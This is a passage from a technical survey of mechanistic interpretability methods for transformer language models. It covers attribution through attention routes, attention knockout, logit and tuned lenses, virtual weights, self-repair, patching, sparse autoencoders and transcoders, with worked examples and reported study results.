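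By that layer, however, the vector at position $j$ already contains information from other tokens. The method therefore estimates the share $m^{\ell-1}_{js}$ of that vector that comes from input token $s$, and divides the logits accordingly:

$$\Delta(w \leftarrow s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j \le t} \Delta_\ell(w \leftarrow j)\; m^{\ell-1}_{js}$$

In Ferrando and colleagues' example, one position adds 10 logits to the word "time" in one layer, and another adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its contribution to "time" is $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ logits.

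Subtracting the scores for two words shows why the model preferred one over the other. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gave "has" 3.1 more logits than "have", and ALTI-Logit showed that the model relied on "report", the word the verb must agree with. On several sets of grammatical test sentences, ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive word higher than methods based on gradients or deleting tokens did. A simpler version, which assumed that each position still held only its own token, did about as well overall but worse when the subject was far from the verb.

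This comparison judged methods against grammar, not against interventions on the model. If a model chose the right verb because of an irrelevant word, a faithful method should rank that word first, but it would score lower here for doing so. The method also leaves the MLP layers' direct contributions to the logits as a separate sum that it doesn't trace back to any token. This omission matters because Ferrando and colleagues found that those contributions help the model choose grammatical words.

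Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, brought the MLP layers into the graph as edges from a position to itself. Their method starts at the final vector and works down, keeping only the edges that matter enough to the node they enter. Each node's vector $y$ is a sum of incoming vectors, and an edge's importance depends on how close its vector $z$ is to that sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

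The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's importance is its proximity divided by the total for the node. If two one-entry vectors, 3 and 1, add up to 4, their importances are 75% and 25%. But if the vectors are 6 and −2, which also add up to 4, the −2 has an importance of zero, even though removing it would raise the sum to 6. The method can therefore miss a head that suppresses something.

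In GPT-2 Small, the routes for the indirect-object task (John gave a drink to Mary) largely consisted of heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. They also included heads that were active in almost every sentence, which Ferrando and Voita filtered out by comparing the routes with those for sentences naming three different people. The method took 5 seconds for 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. Like the path expansion, it treats the attention weights as given, so it leaves out an earlier head's effect on which tokens a later head attends to. Induction heads depend on this effect.

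Including the MLP layers makes the graph more complete, but it also departs from the routing account, because an edge from a position to itself doesn't represent movement. Such an edge shows that an MLP layer supplied part of the vector, but not what the layer computed.

### How many edges does a prediction need?

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) used a similar graph in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* to study how much of a model a prediction depends on. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 100 tokens, the graph has about 5 million edges. Their method ranks the edges into each node by the size of the vectors they carry, and builds a subgraph downwards from the final vector. They then ran the model with all edges outside the subgraph set to zero, to test directly whether the chosen edges are enough. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sentences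 from Wikipedia.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and 1% recovered 40–60% of the probability mass. Beyond that, small improvements required many more edges. Predicting rare words also tended to require more edges than predicting common ones.

Attention edges, which represent movements, make up more than 99% of the full graph, but in Qwen3-14B they made up only about half of the 0.1% subgraph. Roughly 20% were MLP edges and 30% were residual connections. If the same proportions held in the 100-token graph, the subgraph would include about 1,000 of the 3,200 MLP edges, nearly a third, but only about 2,500 of some 5 million attention edges. The model can pick its top token without most individual movements, but it needs much of what the MLP layers add.

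Most edges in the small subgraph came from the earlier layers. Edges added later came increasingly from attention in the later layers and refined the probabilities of less likely tokens. This fits the Llama-3 addition study, where the model didn't need attention in the last 15 layers to get the right answer. Late attention may still affect the rest of the distribution, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

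These percentages are upper limits, because a better ranking might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well. Setting edges to zero can also give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. Kervadec and colleagues tried a less disruptive way of removing attention edges and got consistent results.

### Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout tests whether a model relies on a path between two token positions by blocking attention between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity, so that the softmax gave it a weight of exactly zero, in every head across a window of neighbouring layers (9 of 48 in GPT-2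 XL and 5 of 28 in GPT-J). They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Both models had answered all of the roughly 1,200 prompts correctly before the intervention.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation in the prompt first, and then information from the subject.

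So far the routing account works, with two movements in a definite order. But "Apple" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it from there. Geva and colleagues looked for its origin by projecting the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and checking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia uses in paragraphs about the subject, a much higher share than in the bare embeddings. When the researchers switched off different parts of the model, they found that the early MLP layers were the main source of these associations. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the right attribute, often using subject–attribute pairs stored in the heads' own matrices.

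Information does travel from the subject to the answer, but the model looked up most of it at the subject's position. A record of movements would show this transfer but not the lookup that came before it.

Later studies confirm the path more clearly than the division of labour. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 672 facts. Blocking the link from the subject to the last position reduced the correct answer's probability in GPT-2 and in Mamba models, which use state-space layers instead of attention. Llama 3 and Mistral showed a pattern similar to GPT-2's. GPT-2 depended on the relation in very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on it only in later ones. Blocking the last position in Mamba-1 from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, and the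 researchers had no explanation.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, restoring the early attention outputs in a damaged run had a large effect, but corrupting the same outputs had little. The researchers considered the corruption test too weak, and a third test, which set the outputs to zero, supported the restoration result. Early attention at the subject's last token can also gather the parts of a name, so its importance doesn't necessarily mean that the facts are stored there.

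*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found activity at both the subject's positions and the last position in every language model it tested. LLaVA-style vision-language models are built on the same language models, but only the last position was active when a picture replaced the subject's name. The early lookup at the subject's positions therefore depends on how the subject enters the model as well as on the available connections.

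Knockout changes more than the chosen link. If a position can't read one part of the input, the total it receives from the rest may also change. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) measured this in a model comparing two images. Blocking selected heads from reading the first image while processing the second lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, but it also pushed the length of the residual stream vector outside its normal range in about half the cases. In one set of 500 examples, accuracy fell by only 3 points in the cases that stayed within that range.

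The study then kept the total attention to the first image constant and either spread it evenly or shuffled it. Nearly all cases stayed within the normal range, and accuracy on those cases fell by 18 to 19 points. How the heads distributed their attention therefore mattered, but simply blocking attention could not have shown this reliably.

### When either of two paths is enough

A small effect from a knockout doesn't show that a link is unused. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a study from November 2026, gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter inside it. The model had to list the letters inside every heart, for example, from left to right. After each comma, it needed to know how far along the strip it had got. It mainly learned this by reading the letter it had just written, which the researchers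 tested by blocking that link in different layers:

| Layers in which the comma could not read the last letter | Next letter still correct |
|---|---|
| 0–24 | 96.9% |
| 20–35 | 96.9% |
| All 36 layers (0–35) | 27.4% |

When the link was blocked everywhere, the model usually wrote the same letter again. Either range of layers was enough by itself, so a researcher who blocked only one would have concluded that the link hardly mattered. Using 5- and 9-layer windows in the factual-recall experiments could lead to underestimating a link for the same reason.

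Information can also take different paths through the positions. When the question asked for a single letter, 32 heads at the answer position normally read it from the image. Stopping these heads from reading the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because tokens between the name of the shape and the answer position had also read the letter. Blocking only those tokens left 96.4% correct. With both blocked, only 2.6% stayed correct. A method that reports one best path per token would miss such backup paths.

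Gandikota and colleagues also found that the path from the word naming the shape to the answer position carried the location of the matching panel, not the word itself or the letter. At the shape word, 16 heads matched the request against the panels and stored this location, which other heads carried to the answer position. When the researchers replaced what those other heads read with what they had read in a run with a different image and question, the model answered with the letter at the copied location in its own image in 87.5% of cases. No single MLP layer at the shape word had the same effect, so attention seems to have done most of the matching.

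## What does adding up the contributions of heads and layers explain?

Adding up the contributions shows exactly how much each attention head and MLP layer directly adds to a logit. It doesn't show why a component wrote what it did. It also doesn't show what the logit would be without that component, because later components read what earlier ones wrote and change their own output in response. This approach splits the residual stream by the component that wrote each part, not by the position the information came from, so it can cover MLP layers as well as heads, unlike a routing account.

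### Two ways to read the sum

The logit lens decodes the whole stream after an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_t^{\ell}) = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_t^{\ell})$$

Here LN is the model's final normalisation. The result is a complete set of logits for every layer, so we can follow how the prediction develops.

Direct logit attribution instead takes a single contribution $c$ and a single token $w$. It fixes the normalisation scale at its value for the finished stream, $s(h_t^{L})$, and computes how much $c$ adds to the logit of $w$:

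$$\text{DLA}_w(c) = u_w \cdot \left(\frac{c - m(c)}{s(h_t^{L})} \odot \gamma\right)$$

The vector $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$. With the scale fixed, the terms for all contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant from the normalisation's offset.

Take "The keys to the cabinet" again, and an invented model with two layers of one head each and a stream with two entries. Its final normalisation only divides by the root mean square. The unembedding vectors are $(5, 5)$ for "are" and $(5, -5)$ for "is". The final stream at "cabinet" is $(14, 2)$, which has a root mean square of 10, so a contribution $(p, q)$ adds $(p+q)/2$ to the logit of "are" and $(p-q)/2$ to the logit of "is":

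| Component | Contribution | Added to "are" | Added to "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "cabinet" | (4, −2) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Head 1 | (1, 3) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| MLP layer 1 | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| MLP layer 2 | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | (14, 2) | 8 | 6 | 2 |

MLP layer 1 adds a lot to both logits but doesn't affect the choice between them. For this reason, researchers often attribute the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. In this example, head 1 contributes most to the preference for "are".

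At the embedding, the logit lens gives 9.5 for "is" and 3.2 for "are". After layer 1 it gives 6.3 for "is" and 7.7 for "are", and at the end 6 and 8. The logit lens therefore shows that the preference switched from "is" to "are" in layer 1, and the attribution shows that head 1 was responsible.

Subtracting head 1's vector before the normalisation would lower the logit of "are" by 1.5 rather than 2, because the subtraction would also change the scale. Baroni and colleagues closed this gap in GPT-2 Small by removing LayerNorm. They also fine-tuned a control model for equally long with LayerNorm in place. Its gap still averaged 58% of the typical true change, so the fine-tuning alone didn't close it.

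*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses attention patterns to split each head's term by source position, then sums the results over each of two parts of the prompt to compare how much each part adds to a logit. Unlike ALTI-Logit, this method counts only what each position supplied in the last step and doesn't trace it back to the input tokens.

### Why the logit lens needed tuning

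The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, who found that GPT-2's decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. The lens worked much less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

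The lens was also biased. Averaged over many texts, it gave some tokens far more probability than the model did. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues gave two reasons for these failures. The lens sets all later contributions to zero, but their average may be far from zero, and the model may depend on that average. Layers also represent information differently, so the unembedding matrix can misread a vector from an earlier layer. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

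$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_t^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_t^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, without changing the model. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most affected the lens and removed them from the model's vectors. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

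The correction matters most in the middle layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) decoded what individual units write to the stream. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 5–8% with the plain unembedding and 30–36% with a learned linear map. In one example, where the model had to produce "worst" from "best", the relevant computation became visible six layers earlier with the map than with the plain unembedding. Direct logit attribution also uses the plain unembedding, so a middle-layer component with an attribution near zero may still have written something that later layers use.

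The tuned lens isn't always better than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both on language models that also take images as input. At the image positions, the tuned lens did better on one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and worse on the other three.

### Predicting the output or reading the stream

A lens that predicts the final output well may be worse at showing the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced in July 2026, compares both lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens. This lens is based on the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over many prompts and over the current and all later positions:

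$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_t^{\ell}) = W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_t^{\ell})$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the current vector would affect the model's current or later output. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers, and the tuned lens mostly showed "red" without the intermediate steps. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the most steps and the tuned lens the fewest.

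In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and nearly all of the lens's advantage in prediction came from the constant $b_\ell$. A constant makes the same prediction for every input. This may help explain why, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common words dominated the tuned lens's early predictions but not the logit lens's.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests why training on the final output has this effect. If a model is processing text about basketball, a fitted map learns to predict everything that usually follows from basketball, including concepts that only later layers will compute. A derivative measures the effect of a push too small to trigger most of that later computation, so it stays closer to what the vector contains now. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B. The review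 also notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the improvement came from including later positions.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the opposite ranking in older, smaller models. The logit lens performed best at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The ranking depends partly on what researchers want a lens to find, since the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token.

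Barez and colleagues warn that finding a concept with a lens doesn't show that the model uses it. The Anthropic paper tested whether the model used the intermediate concept by removing each lens's direction for it. On prompts that required several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

### Virtual weights

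Explaining why a component wrote something requires knowing what it read. One way to find out is to compute the virtual weights, the product of the later component's input matrix and an earlier component's output matrix:

$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\; W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$$

If a head writes only to the first entry of the stream and a later neuron reads only the second, the product of the head's output weights and the neuron's input weights is zero, and the neuron can't respond to the head directly. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, so they show which connections are possible, but not which ones the model uses on a particular text.

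Elhage and colleagues summarised the strength of such a connection in a composition score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert_F}$$

The notation $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For attention heads, the earlier head's OV matrix replaces $W_{\text{out}}$, and the later head's OV or QK matrix replaces $W_{\text{in}}$.

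The score is informative in very small models but too noisy to be useful in larger ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested it in GPT-2 Small on heads that earlier researchers had linked to the indirect-object task (John gave a drink to Mary). A duplicate-token head detects the repeated name. Inhibition heads pass on a signal based on this, and a mover head then copies the other name instead. Heads known to interact in this way did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen heads.

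Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into simpler pieces with the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the stream along one direction, $v_k$, and writes along one direction, $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. The connections now stood out. In one inhibition head, a single piece's score for connection to the mover head was five standard deviations above the inhibition head's average. The duplicate-token head was connected to the inhibition heads through two pieces. These heads therefore use channels of only one or two dimensions in a 768-dimensional stream. The method found such channels for query and value composition, but not for key composition, which induction heads rely on.

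Deleting the strongest piece of an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with its write direction, multiplied by a number they chose. Changing this number switched the mover head from avoiding the first name to avoiding the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a position in the sentence rather than a name. An attention pattern would show which position the inhibition head read, but not whether it passed on a position or a name.

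### A list of objects

Merullo and colleagues used these channels to explain why GPT-2 Small is bad at remembering lists. Each prompt listed several objects to buy, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. They tested 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The model became less accurate as the lists grew, and it tended to predict the last object whether or not it was correct.

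Varying one channel was not enough to make the mover head attend to every object on a longer list, so the researchers varied the strength of three channels together and recorded which object the head attended to most. The three strengths form a three-dimensional space, which split into regions according to the place in the list that the head attended to most. The regions shrank as lists grew longer, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

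Setting the three channels to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four objects. Choosing the region requires knowing the correct place, so this method doesn't enable the model to solve the task by itself. The result shows that the channels help determine which object the model copies, and that crowding in them is one plausible reason for its errors.

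This approach is harder to apply to most current models because they use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices. A single QK matrix therefore can't describe a head at all distances. Merullo and colleagues also relied on earlier research to know which heads to examine.

### When later heads erase an earlier contribution

A contribution can have a large attribution but almost no net effect, because later components may cancel it. Researchers found a clear example in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers. They took the output $b$ of one head in the first layer and measured how much of it was present in another vector $a$, either the stream or a later head's output:

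$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}$$

A ratio of 1 means that all of $b$ remains, and 0 means that none of it does. A negative ratio means that $a$ points against $b$ and would cancel some of it. Across 300 texts, the stream's median ratio was about 1 through the second layer, then fell to about 0 after the third layer's attention. Six heads in the third layer caused most of this drop, with a combined median ratio of −0.90.

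The researchers then subtracted the first head's output from the values that the third-layer heads copy, but left it in the stream everywhere else. Most of the erasure stopped, so the six heads were responding to what the first head had written.

If the first head adds 3 to a logit, erasure at this rate would subtract about 2.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. A list of the largest attributions would still include both terms.

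The researchers also looked for prompts on which attribution would mislead, and tested four of them:

| Prompt | Model's preference | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" over "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" over "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | "\_\_" over "get" | 3.02 |
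| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" over "church" | 0.94 |

The first-layer head had a sizeable attribution on all four. Replacing its input with 300 versions of unrelated text barely changed these attributions, so the head can't have been using the words in the prompt to choose the answer. The same replacement greatly changed the values for other heads with high attributions.

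The researchers chose these prompts deliberately, so the prompts show that attribution can mislead but not how often it does. The cancellation also occurred in ordinary text. At about 30,000 positions, the first head's attribution had a correlation of −0.72 with the attribution of what the six heads wrote in response to it. Its correlation with the attribution of the six heads' entire output, which also serves other purposes, was only −0.16.

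An erased contribution may still be useful, because layers can read it before it is erased. Erasing it may free space in the stream for other information, as Elhage and colleagues suggested.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later layers compensate when researchers ablate a component. The ablation can therefore make the component look unimportant even though it had a large direct effect in the normal run.

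Erasure produces self-repair automatically. If the first head in gelu-4l adds 3 to a logit and the six later heads erase 2.7 of that, ablating the first head leaves the later heads with nothing to erase, so the logit falls by only about 0.3. Normalisation can have a similar effect, as in the earlier example, where removing head 1 lowered the logit of "are" by 1.5 instead of 2. Self-repair could also come from a backup head, which contributes only when the main one is missing.

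In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared attributions with the effects of interventions in two reward models. A reward model gives an answer a single score, which developers use to train language models. The score is a linear function of the final stream, so it can be attributed in the same way as a logit. In both models, the last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 examples of each kind.

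Nadaf then took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. One part at a time, Nadaf replaced the output of each of the 64 attention and MLP parts on the better answer with its output on the worse one. Replacing parts with larger attributions did not generally have larger effects. The average rank correlation between attribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, though each average covers only three pairs of answers. In one pair, the last MLP layer had the largest attribution (5.6 points), but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP layer's output had the largest effect, at 30.3 points.

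Nadaf attributes this to parallel paths that compensate for the late MLP layers. That can't fully explain the result for the last one, because only the final normalisation comes after it. A simpler explanation is that the last MLP layer wrote nearly the same vector for both answers, so exchanging the two changed little, however much each adds to the score. The effect of the first MLP layer is several times the average 6.4-point difference in score between better and worse answers of this type, so the replacement may have disrupted the model instead of just making the better answer look like the worse one.

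### Patching a component or a path

Patching can measure causal effects that attribution can't, because the model recomputes everything after the change. Patching a whole component measures its total effect, while path patching separates the effects that pass through different later components.

A small example with a backup head shows the difference. Head A adds 3 to a logit. Head B, in a later layer, adds whatever is missing from 3, so it normally adds nothing:

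| What we remove | Added by A | Added by B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A's output everywhere | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A's output only from the direct path to the logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's output only from what B reads | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Attribution gives A a value of 3 and B a value of 0. These values are correct for the normal run but leave out B's role as a backup. Patching A as a whole suggests that A has no effect. Patching the paths separately shows that A raises the logit by 3 directly and lowers it by 3 through B.

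Getting this information takes a lot of computation. For one pair of answers on one of Nadaf's 32-layer models, attribution took about 10 seconds, whereas patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes. Patching single heads takes longer, because a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,056 heads and MLP layers. It also has about 541,000 pairs of an earlier and a later component, even without counting queries, keys and values separately, and testing whole paths takes longer still.

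Patching components one at a time can also be a poor guide to how they work together. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The study ranked the components by the effect of patching each one alone, then started from a fully patched model and restored them in that order. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components before it worked properly again. A component that matters in the intact model may be useless without the components that supply its input, so a ranking of separate effects doesn't identify a group of components that can do the task together.

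## Can the stream be split into features?

Researchers can split the stream into features, but only approximately. They train a second network to describe each vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, many of which stand for something recognisable, such as "plural noun". With a related method, they can trace how earlier features produce later ones on a given prompt. Tracing has revealed intermediate steps that a record of movements would miss, but the method leaves an error at every layer and doesn't explain the attention patterns.

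### Why heads and layers may be the wrong units

A head or an MLP layer usually does many jobs. In GPT-2 Small, Merullo and colleagues traced the signal for avoiding a repeated name to one of the 64 pieces of a head's matrix, so the other 63 can do other jobs. Single neurons are smaller units, but many respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

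The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The cost is that features interfere. Suppose a stream with two entries has to hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

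If only $f_2$ is present, with strength 1, a neuron that reads along $f_1$ gets $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU turns this into zero, so the interference does no harm. But if $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both present with strength 1, the stream is $(-1, 0)$, and a neuron that reads along $f_2$ gets $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues count superposition among several hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others.

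### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the useful directions don't line up with neurons or with entries of the stream, and researchers have to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from millions of a model's vectors. It turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

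$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives the direction of one feature. Training usually keeps these columns at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate.

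For the vector at "cabinet", the result might be 3 times a "furniture" direction, plus 2 times an "earlier plural noun" direction, plus a few dozen other terms and an error. The SAE supplies only the numbers and directions, so people or other language models name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. If $h$ is exactly 3 times one feature's direction, a strength of $z$ gives a loss of $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore outputs too small a value even when it identifies the right feature. Newer variants avoid this. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned SAE, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate.

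It is less clear that SAEs find the units the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known properties (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). So even if people can name a feature and change the output by altering it, that is weak evidence that the SAE has recovered the model's own units.

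### Splitting contributions instead of the stream

An SAE can take as its input either the accumulated stream or the output of a single attention or MLP layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose the layer outputs, which they compare to tributaries flowing into a river, because the accumulated stream is harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues studied layer outputs for the same reason. Splitting these outputs into features also shows where each feature entered the stream, which splitting the accumulated stream does not.

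In a study of subject-verb agreement, SAEs trained on all 12 attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly all the vectors. But SAEs trained on an untrained copy of Pythia explained about the same share, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean anything.

The stronger evidence comes from interventions. The researchers used pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and gave a feature in one prompt the value it has in the other. They then measured how much this closed the normal gap between the two prompts, either in the value of a later feature or in the model's preference between singular and plural forms of 367 verbs.

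One feature in the first MLP layer is high on plural nouns. In prompts such as "The dogs that the woman sees", setting this feature at "dogs" to its value for a singular noun closed 75% of the gap between plural and singular prompts in a last-position feature that helps select plural verbs. The information reached the last position both directly from the noun and through the token just after it. A routing account could describe both routes, but it could not show that they carried number, or in what form. Almost all the number features were high for plurals and low for singulars, so the singular seems to be the model's default, which a plural noun has to suppress.

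Adding a feature can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that feature for the task. Adding another feature at the last position strongly favoured plural verbs. But in normal operation its value followed the noun inside the relative clause ("woman") and not the subject ("dogs"), so the model wasn't using it for this agreement.

### Transcoders

A list of features describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. For example, an SAE on an MLP layer's output can detect "plural verb next" without showing which properties of the input led the layer to write that. A transcoder helps show this because it predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its units reads the stream along one direction and writes along another, like a neuron, but training makes only a few units active at a time. The units can then replace the MLP layer in a description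 of the computation.

This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs at three depths of an image-generation model, separately for its image and text vectors. In all six comparisons, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output as well as the SAEs or slightly better, with the same number of active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the cross-layer transcoder, whose units read at one layer but write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. With $a^{k}$ for the strengths of the units that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$ is:

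$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. Given an analogy between capitals and countries as a prompt, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. But the original model may work through such a chain, in which case the shorter explanation describes a different mechanism.

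The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active at an average position, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, and tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted with less than 80% confidence. It chose the same next token as the original half the time. The match can be much closer on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the prompts of its own study.

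### Building an attribution graph

Even a good transcoder makes errors that grow from layer to layer. An attribution graph avoids this by describing one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
2. Run the transcoder on the recorded streams to find which features are active at each position, and how strongly.
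3. Subtract the transcoder's prediction from each MLP output, and keep the remainder as an "error node". With these remainders added back, the substitute model gives exactly the original logits for this prompt.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed. Each feature's input is now a linear function of earlier features, so draw an edge for each effect.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold, and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
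6. Group features with similar roles by hand, and label the groups.

The weight of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from that feature's write direction to the later feature's read direction, through the stream alone or through one or more heads. This is the same path expansion as in an attention-only model, except that each path stops at a transcoder feature.

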